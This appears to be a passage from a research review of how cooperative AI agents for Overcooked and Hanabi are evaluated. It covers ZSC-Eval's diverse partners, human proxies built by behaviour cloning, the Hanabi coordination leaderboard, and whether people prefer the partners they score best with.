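The games with people suggest that FCP came first both in simulation and with people because its training had prepared it for some of the things people do. People spent much of the game standing still, which self-play and PP agents rarely encounter in training. FCP had practised with untrained partners that also stand still, and BCP with a model of people. Participants also used both cooking pots about equally, as FCP did, while the other agents strongly preferred one.

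*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that participants in an Overcooked study followed several conventions. The convention learned through plain self-play worked well in about half of the situations where conventions mattered. A test with a single self-play partner could therefore miss much of what an agent needs to do with people.

### How ZSC-Eval makes its partners

Wang and colleagues designed ZSC-Eval to produce varied partners. Its rankings matched those from trials with people more closely than rankings from trained self-play partners did. It works in four steps.

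First, the program gives each potential partner its own preferences by changing what it earns points for:

partner's reward = game reward + sum of (weight × event) over a list of events

The events include picking up an onion, fetching a dish and delivering a soup. Picking up an onion can have a weight of −20, 0 or 10, and a partner with a weight of −20 will avoid onions and leave them to its teammate. At most three events can have a nonzero weight. The formula also keeps the ordinary game reward, sometimes at a tenth of its value, so that the partner still has a reason to cooperate.

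Second, each potential partner trains alongside a teammate that earns only the ordinary game reward. The teammate learns to work with the partner's habits and becomes an approximate best response to it. Wang and colleagues discarded pairs that couldn't deliver a single soup. They generated up to 194 potential partners per layout.

Third, the program chooses a smaller set of partners so that the best responses to them differ as much as possible. Choosing partners that behave differently wouldn't be enough, because a partner that stands in a corner and one that wanders about doing nothing both require the teammate to do all the cooking.

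To compare best responses, the program counts how often each one causes each event. The similarity of two best responses is the sum, over all events, of one count multiplied by the other. These similarities form a square table, and its determinant is the Best Response Diversity, or BR-Div. For two best responses,

BR-Div = (similarity of 1 with itself) × (similarity of 2 with itself) − (similarity of 1 with 2)²

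Suppose the first fetches six onions and no dishes. If the second fetches six dishes and no onions, BR-Div is 36 × 36 − 0² = 1,296. If the second fetches four of each, BR-Div is 36 × 32 − 24² = 576. If the second does the same as the first, BR-Div is 36 × 36 − 36² = 0.

The program repeatedly draws sets of partners, favouring those with high BR-Div, and keeps the best set it finds. To include weaker players, it then adds earlier versions of the chosen partners, from when their teams scored about half as much. The final test uses 20 or 30 partners, depending on the layout.

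Fourth, ZSC-Eval divides the tested agent's score with each partner by the score of that partner's best response. This fraction is called Best Response Proximity, or BR-Prox. The overall result is the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of these fractions.

The invented scores below show how this can reverse an order based on average points:

| Partner | Best response | Agent A | A's share | Agent B | B's share |
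|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 190 | 0.95 | 140 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 200 | 180 | 0.90 | 150 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 60 | 24 | 0.40 | 54 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 0.25 | 36 | 0.90 |
| Overall | | mean 101 | 0.65 | mean 95 | 0.83 |

Agent A earns more points on average because it does very well with the two strong partners. Agent B gets close to the best possible result with the weak partners, where few points are available, and ranks first on BR-Prox.

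Wang and colleagues prefer BR-Prox because an average of raw scores gives most weight to partners with whom agents can score high. BR-Prox also lets them compare partners of different skill. They found that current agents fall further short of the best response with expert partners than with moderate ones, a difference that is easy to miss in raw scores.

But a developer who wants people to score as many points as possible should prefer agent A if the four partners represent people fairly. The interquartile mean also leaves out the worst quarter of the results, so agent A's overall result would still be 0.65 if it scored nothing with partner 4. A complete failure with one partner in four matters a great deal for an agent that will work with the public, so its results with each partner need checking too.

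### Does ZSC-Eval favour HSP?

HSP may have an advantage in ZSC-Eval because its practice partners resemble the test partners. Wang and colleagues point to the same problem in tests with self-play partners. They found that self-play populations learned similar behaviour even when they differed in random seeds, settings and network designs, so holding some of these agents back for testing doesn't make them truly unfamiliar.

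Wang and colleagues say that HSP builds its training population "analogously" to their test population, using rewards for particular events. They also based most of ZSC-Eval's code on HSP's.

ZSC-Eval and HSP reportedly differ in two main ways. ZSC-Eval selects partners using BR-Div, while HSP uses a simpler method to keep half of its pool. ZSC-Eval also restricts the possible rewards to encourage more reasonable behaviour. In addition, HSP practises with some partners made by MEP's method. These differences affect which partners end up in each set, but both sets can still contain partners with much the same kinds of preference, so HSP has probably had more relevant practice for this test than FCP or MEP.

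ZSC-Eval's results are consistent with HSP gaining an advantage from similar training, but they don't prove it. HSP came first in 48% of the simulated Overcooked rankings, and MEP was next with 30%. In a simulated football game, where ZSC-Eval also built partners from event rewards, HSP scored 0.80 and TrajeDi 0.81, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. Any such advantage wasn't enough to put HSP clearly ahead in football.

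The human trial is a better check, because an unfair advantage should make HSP rank higher in ZSC-Eval than with people. On Coordination Ring, HSP ranks second in ZSC-Eval and third with people. However, it also ranks second with human proxies, which don't involve event rewards. On Counter Circuit, it ranks first with people, so ZSC-Eval, which also ranks it first, could not have placed it higher.

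With HSP left out, a recalculation from the published ranks shows that ZSC-Eval puts the other four agents in the same order as the trials with people on both layouts. Its one mistake in the original comparison was where it placed HSP. This is encouraging for the rest of the ranking, but it is weak evidence. Plain self-play is last in both rankings, which leaves only three agents to order, and a random order of three would be right one time in six.

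Similar training and test partners are a problem only if people behave differently from both. Yu and colleagues, who designed HSP, argue that people have preferences that lower the score. Their example is a player who dislikes onions and insists on making tomato soup, although it takes many extra moves. FCP, whose practice partners had all learned to make onion soup, spoils this player's plan. If many people have preferences of this kind, HSP's practice is useful preparation and the credit ZSC-Eval gives for it is justified.

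Wang and colleagues admit that a designer must choose the events by hand and may leave out some that matter to people. Testing HSP with partners built around events that its training never rewarded could show whether it benefits unfairly. If HSP lost its lead with those partners but kept it with people, the new test would be the misleading one.

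## Do scores with models of human players predict scores with people?

A human proxy learns from records of people playing, so it should be a better stand-in for a person than another trained agent is. How well it ranks agents depends partly on how closely it imitates people and partly on whether some of the tested agents trained with similar proxies.

### How a human proxy is built

The usual way to model human players is behaviour cloning. Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing Overcooked online, in games of about 1,200 timesteps. They threw out incomplete games and those in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone. That left 12 to 17 games per layout. Each game gives one record per player, which lists the situations the player faced and the action they took in each.

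A small neural network then learns to predict the action from the situation. Its input is a set of 64 hand-chosen features, such as the relative position of the nearest onion, the other cook and the nearest pot that is ready. Its output is a probability for each of the six possible actions. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −(average of log *p*), where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the action the person took

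With natural logarithms, an action that the network gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum being averaged, and one that it gave 0.1 adds 2.30. A low loss therefore means that the network usually gave high probabilities to the actions people took. The network becomes a partner when the program uses it to choose an action at every timestep. Carroll and colleagues' clones sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so a clone that stayed in one place for three timesteps had to take a random action.

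Carroll and colleagues randomly split the games for each layout into two halves and trained a clone on each half. One of the tested agents, called the clone-trained agent here, learned a best response to the first clone. The second clone was the human proxy, which the clone-trained agent met only in the test. If the same clone had been used for both training and testing, a high score might have come from learning that clone's quirks. To measure the effect of such familiarity, they also trained an agent directly with the human proxy, and it scored higher than the clone-trained agent.

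Holding out half the games removes only part of this advantage. Both clones learned from the same group of players, using the same 64 features and the same kind of network, so they may well share faults. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their practice clone is probably closer to the test clone than to a real person.

### Carroll and colleagues' two tests

Three of the agents played with both the human proxy and people: the clone-trained agent, the plain self-play agent, and the population-based training (PBT) agent. In PBT, three agents learn together, and the program regularly replaces the worst with an altered copy of the best.

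With the human proxy, the clone-trained agent scored higher than the other two agents, which struggled even to match a clone used as the agent.

Each of the 60 participants in the human trial played all five layouts with only one of the three agents. The clone-trained agent again scored highest overall, significantly ahead of both others, but its lead was smaller than in simulation. It led on three layouts and roughly tied with the better of the other agents on the remaining two. The near-ties appear to have been on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, judging from Carroll and colleagues' explanation.

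The clones also play badly on those two layouts. Most clones paired with themselves score much less than an average person there, but about the same on the other three. An agent that practises with a poor model of people learns to expect the wrong behaviour, and a test partner with the same faults won't expose this. On Counter Circuit, one of the two layouts, the rank correlation between scores with human proxies and scores with people was only 0.60 in the ZSC-Eval trial. A developer can check for this problem before testing any agents by comparing the clone's scores with those of the people it copies.

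The two tests used slightly different agents. After the human trial, Carroll and colleagues improved their training settings and updated the simulated results, but did not repeat the trial. This may explain some of the difference between the two sets of results.

They also removed 41 games from the human data. In some, the person did nothing or the recording was too short. In many others, the player mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would break it. With the uncooperative games put back, the clone-trained agent's lead over PBT was still significant, but its lead over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). A clone of people who were trying to score never behaves like this, so removing these games probably brought the human results closer to the proxy's. The removal is reasonable for predicting how the agent does with willing partners, but some members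 of the public will not cooperate.

### A lead that people reversed

Li and colleagues used Carroll and colleagues' test clone to compare COLE with MEP, FCP, PBT and self-play. COLE scored highest on all five layouts.

In the human trial, each of 130 students played two games on every layout, one with COLE and one with another agent chosen at random. COLE again came first on Asymmetric Advantages, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. On Cramped Room, where players can score well without much coordination, COLE, MEP, FCP and PBT scored about the same. On Coordination Ring, MEP scored slightly higher than COLE.

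Li and colleagues watched the games to find out why. MEP always went round the ring anticlockwise, so people quickly learned to fit in with it. COLE had scored higher with the human proxy, but it chose its route according to the situation, which made it harder to predict and led to more conflicts.

The reversal is small. All 130 students played with COLE, but only about a quarter of them played with each of the other four agents. This makes the human comparison less precise, because the order among those four depends on which students happened to play with each one.

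Scores with the proxy can also depend on the starting position. On Asymmetric Advantages, COLE did well with the proxy from both positions, but the other agents scored nearly three times as much from the right as from the left. A ranking averaged over the two positions may not hold for a person who always plays in the same one.

### Agents that practised with clones

A larger disagreement appears in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, which introduces a method called GAMMA. GAMMA trains a model on recorded games to summarise a player's style in 16 numbers and to predict the player's next action from those numbers and the game so far. Giving the model a new set of 16 numbers produces a new practice partner.

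The model can learn from games between simulated players or from human games. In FCP + GAMMA, for example, the model learns from the games of FCP's usual practice partners, then generates new partners for the agent to practise with. The human-adaptive version, GAMMA-HA, starts with a model trained on simulated players and adjusts it with a little human data to generate partners that play similarly to the recorded people.

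The human trial had 80 participants and nine agents. One of these, CoMeDi, practises with partners that have learned conventions incompatible with one another. The games took place on Counter Circuit and on a new version of it, Multi-strategy Counter, where players can make tomato or onion soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. These are the average team scores with people:

| Agent | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
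|---|---|---|
| GAMMA-HA | 91.1 | 93.1 |
| MEP + GAMMA | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| MEP | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| CoMeDi + GAMMA | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| Clone-trained + GAMMA | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| FCP + GAMMA | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| Clone-trained | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| FCP | 26.2 | 34.4 |

For the six agents trained without human data, results with the human proxy and with people both supported adding GAMMA. With the proxy, FCP, MEP and CoMeDi each did at least as well with GAMMA as without it on every layout. With people, the GAMMA versions scored higher in all six comparisons in the table, although the difference for MEP on Counter Circuit was not significant (p = 0.64).

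The main proxy test left out the agents trained on human data, on the grounds that an agent trained with a clone can exploit a similar clone in the test without being any better with people. A separate test supports this concern. With the human proxy, GAMMA-HA learned faster than the clone-trained agent but had no great advantage by the end of training. With people on Counter Circuit, however, it scored 37.6 points more than the clone-trained agent, or nearly two soups a game. On Multi-strategy Counter, the two agents' scores with people did not differ significantly, so the small final difference with the proxy may have been accurate there.

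Simulation did help identify a failure. In an earlier round of human games, one variant of GAMMA-HA adjusted the whole partner model to the human data instead of only the part that predicts actions. It scored 92 on Counter Circuit, the highest of any agent, but only 34 on Multi-strategy Counter, where the standard variant scored 104. The failing variant had also done badly on that layout with simulated partners. As with cross-play, a proxy may be more useful for rejecting agents than for ranking the good ones.

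Even in trials with people, an agent's rank on one layout only partly predicts its rank on the other. The Spearman correlation between the table's two columns, calculated from the published scores, is 0.58. For example, the clone-trained agent ranks eighth on Counter Circuit and third on Multi-strategy Counter. A proxy's overall ranking across several layouts could therefore be correct without identifying the best agent for a particular layout.

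### Results side by side

*CooT* describes an agent that reads the records of its recent games with a partner and adapts to that partner without further training. Its simulated test partners have hidden preferences for particular game events, like those in ZSC-Eval, and are trained agents instead of clones. CooT has not met them before, but they come from the same original pool as the partners that produced its training data. CooT scored higher than HSP, MEP and several adaptive agents in simulation, and people also named it as a preferred partner. Both results favor CooT, but people's preferences can't be compared directly with team scores. The same is true of the players' ratings in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*.

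| Study | Tested agents | Participants | Layouts | Order with human proxy | Order with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Clone-trained, self-play, PBT | 60 | Three of five | Clone-trained first | Clone-trained first |
| | | | Other two | Clone-trained first | Clone-trained about level with the better of the others |
| Li and colleagues | COLE, MEP, FCP, PBT, self-play | 130 | Asymmetric Advantages, Forced Coordination, Counter Circuit | COLE first | COLE first |
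| | | | Cramped Room | COLE first | COLE, MEP, FCP and PBT about level |
| | | | Coordination Ring | COLE first | MEP first, COLE second |
| *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* | FCP, MEP and CoMeDi, with and without GAMMA | 80 | Counter Circuit, Multi-strategy Counter | GAMMA versions level or ahead | GAMMA versions ahead |
| | GAMMA-HA, clone-trained | | Counter Circuit | Little difference | GAMMA-HA well ahead |
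| | | | Multi-strategy Counter | Little difference | No significant difference |
| *CooT* | CooT and others | 36 | | | |

In these comparisons, the agent that scores highest with the proxy usually comes first or close to first with people. The proxy predicts the size of the lead less reliably. In the trials by Carroll and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, some clear leads in simulation became ties with people, and a near-tie on Counter Circuit became a large gap. The comparisons are also subject to a selection effect, because agents that do badly with the proxy rarely reach a human trial.

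### Human trials can disagree too

Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the human trials rather than from the proxies. On the Counter Circuit layout, people scored higher with COLE than with MEP or FCP in Li and colleagues' trial, but COLE ranked below both in Wang and colleagues' ZSC-Eval trial.

FCP's results with people also differ between studies. Strouse and colleagues found that FCP did at least as well with people as their clone-trained agent on every layout. In the GAMMA trial, people scored about twice as high with the clone-trained agent as with FCP on Counter Circuit, and the gap was larger on Multi-strategy Counter.

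The papers use the same names for agents that were trained differently. Strouse and colleagues built FCP's practice partners from 32 self-play agents, while the GAMMA experiments used eight. Differences in training code, human data and participants could also matter. If the human ranking of FCP and a clone-trained agent changes from one implementation to the next, there is no single ranking for a proxy to match. The proxy and the people therefore need to play with the same saved copies of each agent, and a ranking from one paper is weak evidence against a proxy test in another.

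### A stronger proxy for Hanabi

The Overcooked clones learned from about a dozen games per layout. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) had 147,621 Hanabi games for *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, 101,096 with two players and 46,525 with three. The games came from the website hanab.live, and the players followed the H-Group conventions, a documented collection of signalling techniques. The two-player teams averaged 23.1 points out of 25.

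Even with this much data, plain clones were fragile. Two-player clones paired with themselves lost all three lives, and so scored 0, in 11% to 18% of games. For three-player clones the figure was 66% to 76%. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore added a second stage, in which each clone plays with copies of itself and learns to score more while staying close to its original behaviour. In simplified form, training minimises

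(1 − λ) × (loss from playing badly) + λ × (distance from the clone)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the new player's action probabilities move away from the clone's. A larger λ keeps the player closer to the human records. The two-player proxies used λ = 0.3 and 0.2, and the three-player proxies used 0.1 and 0.15.

After this stage, the two-player proxies averaged 22.6 and 23.0 points with themselves and scored 0 in no more than 0.1% of games. When Dizdarević and colleagues set λ to 0, the player lost touch with human conventions. Their three-player clone averaged 7.2 points with copies of itself and 18.9 with two proxies. The player trained without the penalty managed only 4.0 with itself and 6.9 with two proxies. (It was still improving slowly when training ended, so the comparison is a little unfair to it.)

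### Do the proxies play like people?

Dizdarević and colleagues ran three checks, and the two-player results are the stronger ones.

The first was action prediction. On human games held back from training, the two-player proxies' most likely move matched the person's 63% of the time, compared with 67% for the clones, so the second stage lowered accuracy somewhat. Several moves are often sensible in Hanabi, and the person's move was among the proxy's four most likely 95% of the time. A player makes about 33 moves in a typical two-player game. At these rates, about 12 would differ from the proxy's most likely move, and one or two would fall outside its top four.

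The second check paired the proxies with the original clones. These pairs should have failed if the second stage had replaced the human conventions with private ones. They generally scored much higher than the clones did with themselves, although they tended to either do extremely well or fail completely.

The third compared two measures of behaviour. Information per play is the share of a card's two attributes, colour and number, that a player knows when playing it. Communicativeness is how often a player gives a hint when a hint token is available.

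| Two-player games | Information per play | Communicativeness |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| First proxy | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Second proxy | 0.44 | 0.48 |

These figures are very close, but they are averages, so a player could give the right number of hints at the wrong moments. The proxies' figures also come from games in which each proxy played with copies of itself.

All three checks evaluate a proxy among partners that share its conventions: people on hanab.live, clones of those people, or copies of itself. In the challenge, the proxy plays with agents that may use hints quite differently. Nobody has checked whether it reacts to those agents as a person would, and the ranking depends on those reactions.

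### The two-player leaderboard

The proxies are not public. A research team registers its experiment in advance and receives a key for a single run of 1,000 games. Nobody can therefore train with the test partner or keep trying until the score improves, which extends Carroll and colleagues' precaution to a whole field. Teams may use 3,079 released human games, including 1,858 two-player games. They can also take an optional test in which the agent predicts people's moves in unseen games.

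These are the first two-player results. The prediction loss is the cross-entropy loss described above, so lower is better.

| Agent | Mean score | Median score | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning (level 4) | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Clone-trained | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
| FCP | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 |
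| Plain self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | – |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |

DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, had no special training in Hanabi and played 100 games instead of 1,000. The fifth agent uses the same two-stage method as the proxies but learned only from the released games.

FCP ranks third by mean score, 0.10 points ahead of Other-Play, but Other-Play ranks third by median score, three points ahead of FCP. At least half of Other-Play's games scored 19 or more, so the rest averaged at most 8.8, and many of them were probably zeros. FCP had fewer very good games, but its scores varied less.

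FCP's 0.10-point lead over Other-Play means little. The leaderboard has no error bars, but a mean and a median can't differ by more than one standard deviation, so Other-Play's scores must have a standard deviation of at least 5.1. Over 1,000 independent games, the standard error of its mean is then at least 0.16 points, which is more than FCP's lead. A ranking by mean should therefore treat the two as tied, and which is better depends on how much a lost game matters.

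Second place also depends on access to the proxies' training data, as well as on the agents' general ability to coordinate. The clone-trained agent in the table, which scored below Off-Belief Learning, practised with a clone trained on the released games. Outside the competition, Dizdarević and colleagues trained another version with a clone of the full dataset. It scored 22.59, well above Off-Belief Learning and almost level with the proxies' own 22.76. Access to the full dataset may be a real advantage if the eventual partners are hanab.live players, but it could help much less with people who have never heard of the H-Group conventions.

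In the three-player results, the clone-trained agent drops to fifth of eight by mean score and DeepSeek-R1 comes first, although Off-Belief Learning did not take part.

### Predicting moves and ranking agents

On the leaderboard, predicting people and playing well with a humanlike partner are separate skills. Of the seven agents that took both tests, the plain clone predicts people best but has the lowest score. The clone-trained agent has the second-highest score, although its prediction loss of 10.82 is equivalent to giving each human move a probability of about 1 in 50,000. It learned what to do with a humanlike partner, which often differs from what a person would do in its place. Across the seven agents, the Spearman correlation between prediction quality and mean score is −0.21 (calculated for this report from the table).

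A proxy can predict most human moves and still misrank agents if it mispredicts moves in the few situations where the agents perform differently, such as after a hint that breaks the conventions. It can also predict poorly but rank the agents correctly, if its mistakes lower every agent's score by about the same amount. Prediction accuracy on recorded human games can't show whether a proxy ranks the tested agents correctly, because those agents didn't play in the recorded games.

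Hu and colleagues' trial gives a little indirect evidence that scores with the models predict scores with people. Other-Play ranks above plain self-play on the leaderboard, and people in the trial scored higher with Other-Play than with SAD+AUX, a different self-play agent. But this is only one pair of agents, the trial and the leaderboard used different versions of them, and the people were board game players rather than hanab.live regulars.

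Dizdarević and colleagues say that the ultimate validation of their proxies requires direct play with people, which they leave to future work. They suggest comparing how people play with the proxies and with other people, which would test whether a proxy is a convincing partner. To test the leaderboard's order, hanab.live players would also need to play with the ranked agents themselves, starting with Off-Belief Learning and the clone-trained agent.

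## Do people prefer the partner they score best with?

Even if a simulated test predicted people's team scores perfectly, the agent it ranked highest could be one that people dislike. How often this happens depends on how closely people's preferences follow scores, which seems to differ between Hanabi and Overcooked.

### SmartBot and Other-Play

Siu and colleagues compared SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, with Other-Play, which learned by playing. Each of the 29 participants played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other. Nobody knew which agent was which, and the order varied between participants. Everyone received a $10 gift card, and the highest scorer got another $50.

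After each game, participants rated their agreement with 12 statements, such as "I feel comfortable playing with this agent," on a scale from 1 to 7. At the end, they answered eight questions that compared the two agents directly.

Siu and colleagues expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it. Team scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight comparison questions. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, found it more reliable and easier to understand, and felt it understood them better. They also thought SmartBot played Hanabi better and understood the game better, which the scores did not support.

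Players were split on the eighth question, which asked which agent took more mental effort. Their comments suggest that Other-Play sometimes took little effort because they had given up on it. After the agent ignored several hints, one player complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

Experienced players rated Other-Play lower than novices did. Siu and colleagues divided the participants into 10 novices, who rated their own Hanabi experience at 5 or less out of 7, and 19 experts. On five of the 12 statements, including those about teamwork and comfort, the difference between the agents' ratings depended on the player's experience. Novices rated the two agents about equally. Experts rated SmartBot much as novices did but gave Other-Play clearly lower ratings.

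Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which doesn't work with a partner whose moves they can't predict or interpret. They also point out that experts are likely to be the first users of an AI system in a real job, so their opinion could decide whether anyone else uses it.

Four experts preferred SmartBot even though they had scored much higher with Other-Play:

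| Participant | Total over three games with Other-Play | Total over three games with SmartBot | First partner | Preference for SmartBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68 | 54 | Other-Play | Strong (6 out of 7) |
| 6 | 57 | 28 | Other-Play | Strongest possible |
| 19 | 68 | 48 | SmartBot | Strongest possible |
| 20 | 70 | 35 | Other-Play | Strongest possible |

These players scored roughly 5 to 12 points more per game with Other-Play than with SmartBot. Practice can't explain the gap for the three who played with Other-Play first, because it would have raised their later scores with SmartBot.

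In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's account of the trial, the researchers describe performance and preference as "two separate problems". A developer choosing between the agents by their published self-play scores would have picked Other-Play. People might have lost few or no points as a result, but they would have had the partner they liked less.

### What the Hanabi trial can and can't show

The trial found no clear difference in score (p = 0.709), but this doesn't show that the scores were equal. To show that they were nearly equal, the researchers would have to choose a margin beforehand, such as one point a game, and find that the whole confidence interval for the difference lay within it.

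The effect of practice gives a rough idea of how precise the trial was. Siu and colleagues estimate that scores rose by 5.3 points a game from the first set to the second, and their test statistic implies a standard error of about 2.0. The comparison between agents similarly splits the same games in half, so its standard error was probably close to that. If so, the trial could easily have missed a true difference of three or four points a game. If SmartBot truly scored higher by that much, people's preference for it would partly follow the score.

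The four players in the table avoid this problem, because each scored much higher with one agent and preferred the other. But Siu and colleagues singled them out for their high scores, so their cases show that people can prefer the agent they score worse with, but not how often this happens. A better measure would compare the gap in score with the strength of preference across all 29 players. The gaps varied a lot. Four of the five largest were in favour of Other-Play, but the largest, 57 points over three games, was in favour of SmartBot.

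The trial is also weak evidence that people prefer rule-based agents to learned ones in general, since it included only one of each. More participants would have made the comparison between SmartBot and Other-Play more precise, but would not have shown how people rate other agents. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial with eight agents and 241 people. They rated SmartBot and a variant of Other-Play about equally, and rated agents trained by Off-Belief Learning among the best.

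Other-Play in particular may have bothered people because it is trained on the assumption that its partner has also prepared to play with strangers. Human Hanabi players more often agree on conventions before a game and discuss what went wrong afterwards, and they could do neither with this agent.

### Perceived cooperativity

A larger Hanabi study also found that people rated Piers, a rule-based agent, far above Rainbow, a learned one. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) had 94 students play two games with another person, two with Piers and two with Rainbow.

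The study's purpose was to test two new questionnaires. One measures perceived cooperativity, which is how capable and cooperative a partner seemed during the games just played. It has 14 statements, each rated from 1 to 6. The other measures the feeling of being a team, and includes statements about the player's own contribution. The table gives the average ratings for the whole cooperativity questionnaire, for four single statements, and for the three statements about the player's own contribution taken together:

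| Rating (1–6) | Human partner | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Partner was predictable | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Partner was dependable | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Partner used information I shared | 4.6 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| We were a team | 4.5 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| My own contribution and support | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The rule-based agent came close to the human partner, and players found the two equally predictable. The learned agent was far behind both. Players rated their own contribution about the same whoever they played with, so averaging this rating with the other answers will make the partners look more alike than they seemed to the players.

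Attig and colleagues report no team scores for these games, so we can't tell from their study whether people preferred the partners they scored best with. There is reason to think they did. Rainbow had trained only with Piers, and earlier research found that agents trained with a single partner make more mistakes and lose more games with other partners. People may have rated Rainbow low simply because they did badly with it.

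The choice of partners also limits what the study shows about learned agents. Attig and colleagues chose three partners that they expected to rank in this order, to check that the questionnaires could tell good partners from bad ones. The questionnaires did distinguish them, but a better-trained learned agent might have been rated much higher.

Players found out whether each partner was a person or a program after the games but before the questionnaires, which may have affected how they rated people compared with programs. This is less likely to explain the gap between the two agents, since both were programs.

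### Preferences in Overcooked

In several Overcooked trials, people have preferred the agents they scored best with. Participants in Strouse and colleagues' trial preferred FCP, which also scored highest. In Wang and colleagues' trial, participants' personal rankings generally agreed with the team scores. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), people scored higher with an agent trained by behaviour shaping than with one trained by plain self-play, and also preferred it, on every layout except Forced Coordination.

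Li and colleagues asked players which of two agents they preferred playing with, which cooperated more fluently and which they understood better. They report the answers on a scale where values closer to 1 mean a stronger preference for COLE. The four values for the preference question range from 0.68 to 0.88, consistent with COLE's generally higher scores.

People's preferences matched their scores even on Coordination Ring, where COLE lost its lead. They scored slightly higher with MEP than with COLE and also rated MEP slightly higher. Li and colleagues attribute both results to MEP's predictable route round the ring. In the Hanabi trial, people found SmartBot easier to understand than Other-Play but did not score significantly higher with it.

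### Why the games might differ

The size of the score gaps between agents may explain part of the contrast. Many Overcooked trials include plain self-play agents, which often do badly with people, and few players will prefer a partner that hardly helps them deliver soup. SmartBot and Other-Play had similar average scores, so other qualities could more easily affect which one people preferred. This can't be the whole explanation, because the four Hanabi players in the earlier table preferred SmartBot despite large gaps in score.

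It may also be easier to see what a partner contributes in Overcooked than in Hanabi. Overcooked players can see the whole kitchen, so they can easily tell when an agent slows the team down by blocking the way or waiting at the wrong pot. Hanabi players can see the stacks grow but not their own cards, so they may not learn for several turns whether a partner's odd move was clever or a mistake.

The Hanabi players' ratings were only loosely related to the score. Their agreement with the statement that the team was playing well had a correlation of 0.28 with the score, so the score accounts for about 8% of the variation in those ratings. Their ratings of the agent's play had no significant correlation with the score.

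The length of the games could also matter. An Overcooked round often lasts about a minute, while the Hanabi sessions took 1.5 to 2.5 hours for seven games and the questionnaires. Longer games give people more time to notice a partner's habits and get annoyed by them. Overcooked games lasted four minutes, or 2,400 timesteps, in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), compared with 200 timesteps in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. These trials used different agents, so comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of length, but a trial in which people played both short and long games with the same agents could.

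Another possibility is that some questionnaires measure performance more than liking. Participants in the *CooT* trial ranked agents by their "cooperation ability", which they might reasonably have judged by the score. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* describes a questionnaire on whether players would like to work with the agent again, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity* has separate questions about enjoyment, frustration and ability to coordinate.

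But the question's wording probably isn't the main cause. Strouse et al. and Li et al. asked people directly which partner they preferred, and the answers still followed the scores. In Hanabi, people went against the scores even when asked about performance, calling SmartBot the better player.

Differences in experience fit the evidence better. About two-thirds of the Hanabi players were experts, and they rated Other-Play lower. The novices rated the agents about equally, as they would if they were judging by results. Hanabi experts also know conventions that a partner can break, while Overcooked has fewer conventions to learn. This explanation is still a guess, because the Hanabi trial had only ten novices. A trial of the same two agents with larger groups of beginners and experts could test it.

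### High scores without relying on each other

A team can score well in Overcooked without working together, because one player may do most of the cooking while the other keeps out of the way. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to count how often one player's work depends on the other's.

Their measure describes each action by its preconditions, the facts that must be true before a player can take it, and its effects, the facts that it makes true. Two actions by different players are interdependent if

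effects of the giver's action ⊆ preconditions of the receiver's action

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. Suppose one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other later picks it up. The first action has the effect "onion on counter", which is a precondition of the second, so the two actions are interdependent.

The pair counts as a constructive interdependence if the onion also ends up contributing to the team's goal and does not simply go back and forth. If the second cook returns the onion to the counter and the first takes it back, the exchange is interdependent but not constructive.

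Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot, to play with four agents on two layouts. In Forced Coordination the cooks have to pass things to each other, while in Counter Circuit either cook can make soup alone. These averages with human partners come from the version that Biswas and colleagues published in 2026:

| Agent | Counter Circuit: team score | Counter Circuit: constructive interdependences | Forced Coordination: team score | Forced Coordination: constructive interdependences |
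|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 56.9 | 11.4 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 44.1 | 8.7 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 60.6 | 12.1 |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 35.3 | 7.1 |

On Counter Circuit, teams with COLE delivered almost four soups a game but had only about one constructive interdependence for every two soups. MEP ranked second by score and last by interdependence. The Pearson correlation between the two measures was 0.19 on this layout, compared with 0.81 on Forced Coordination.

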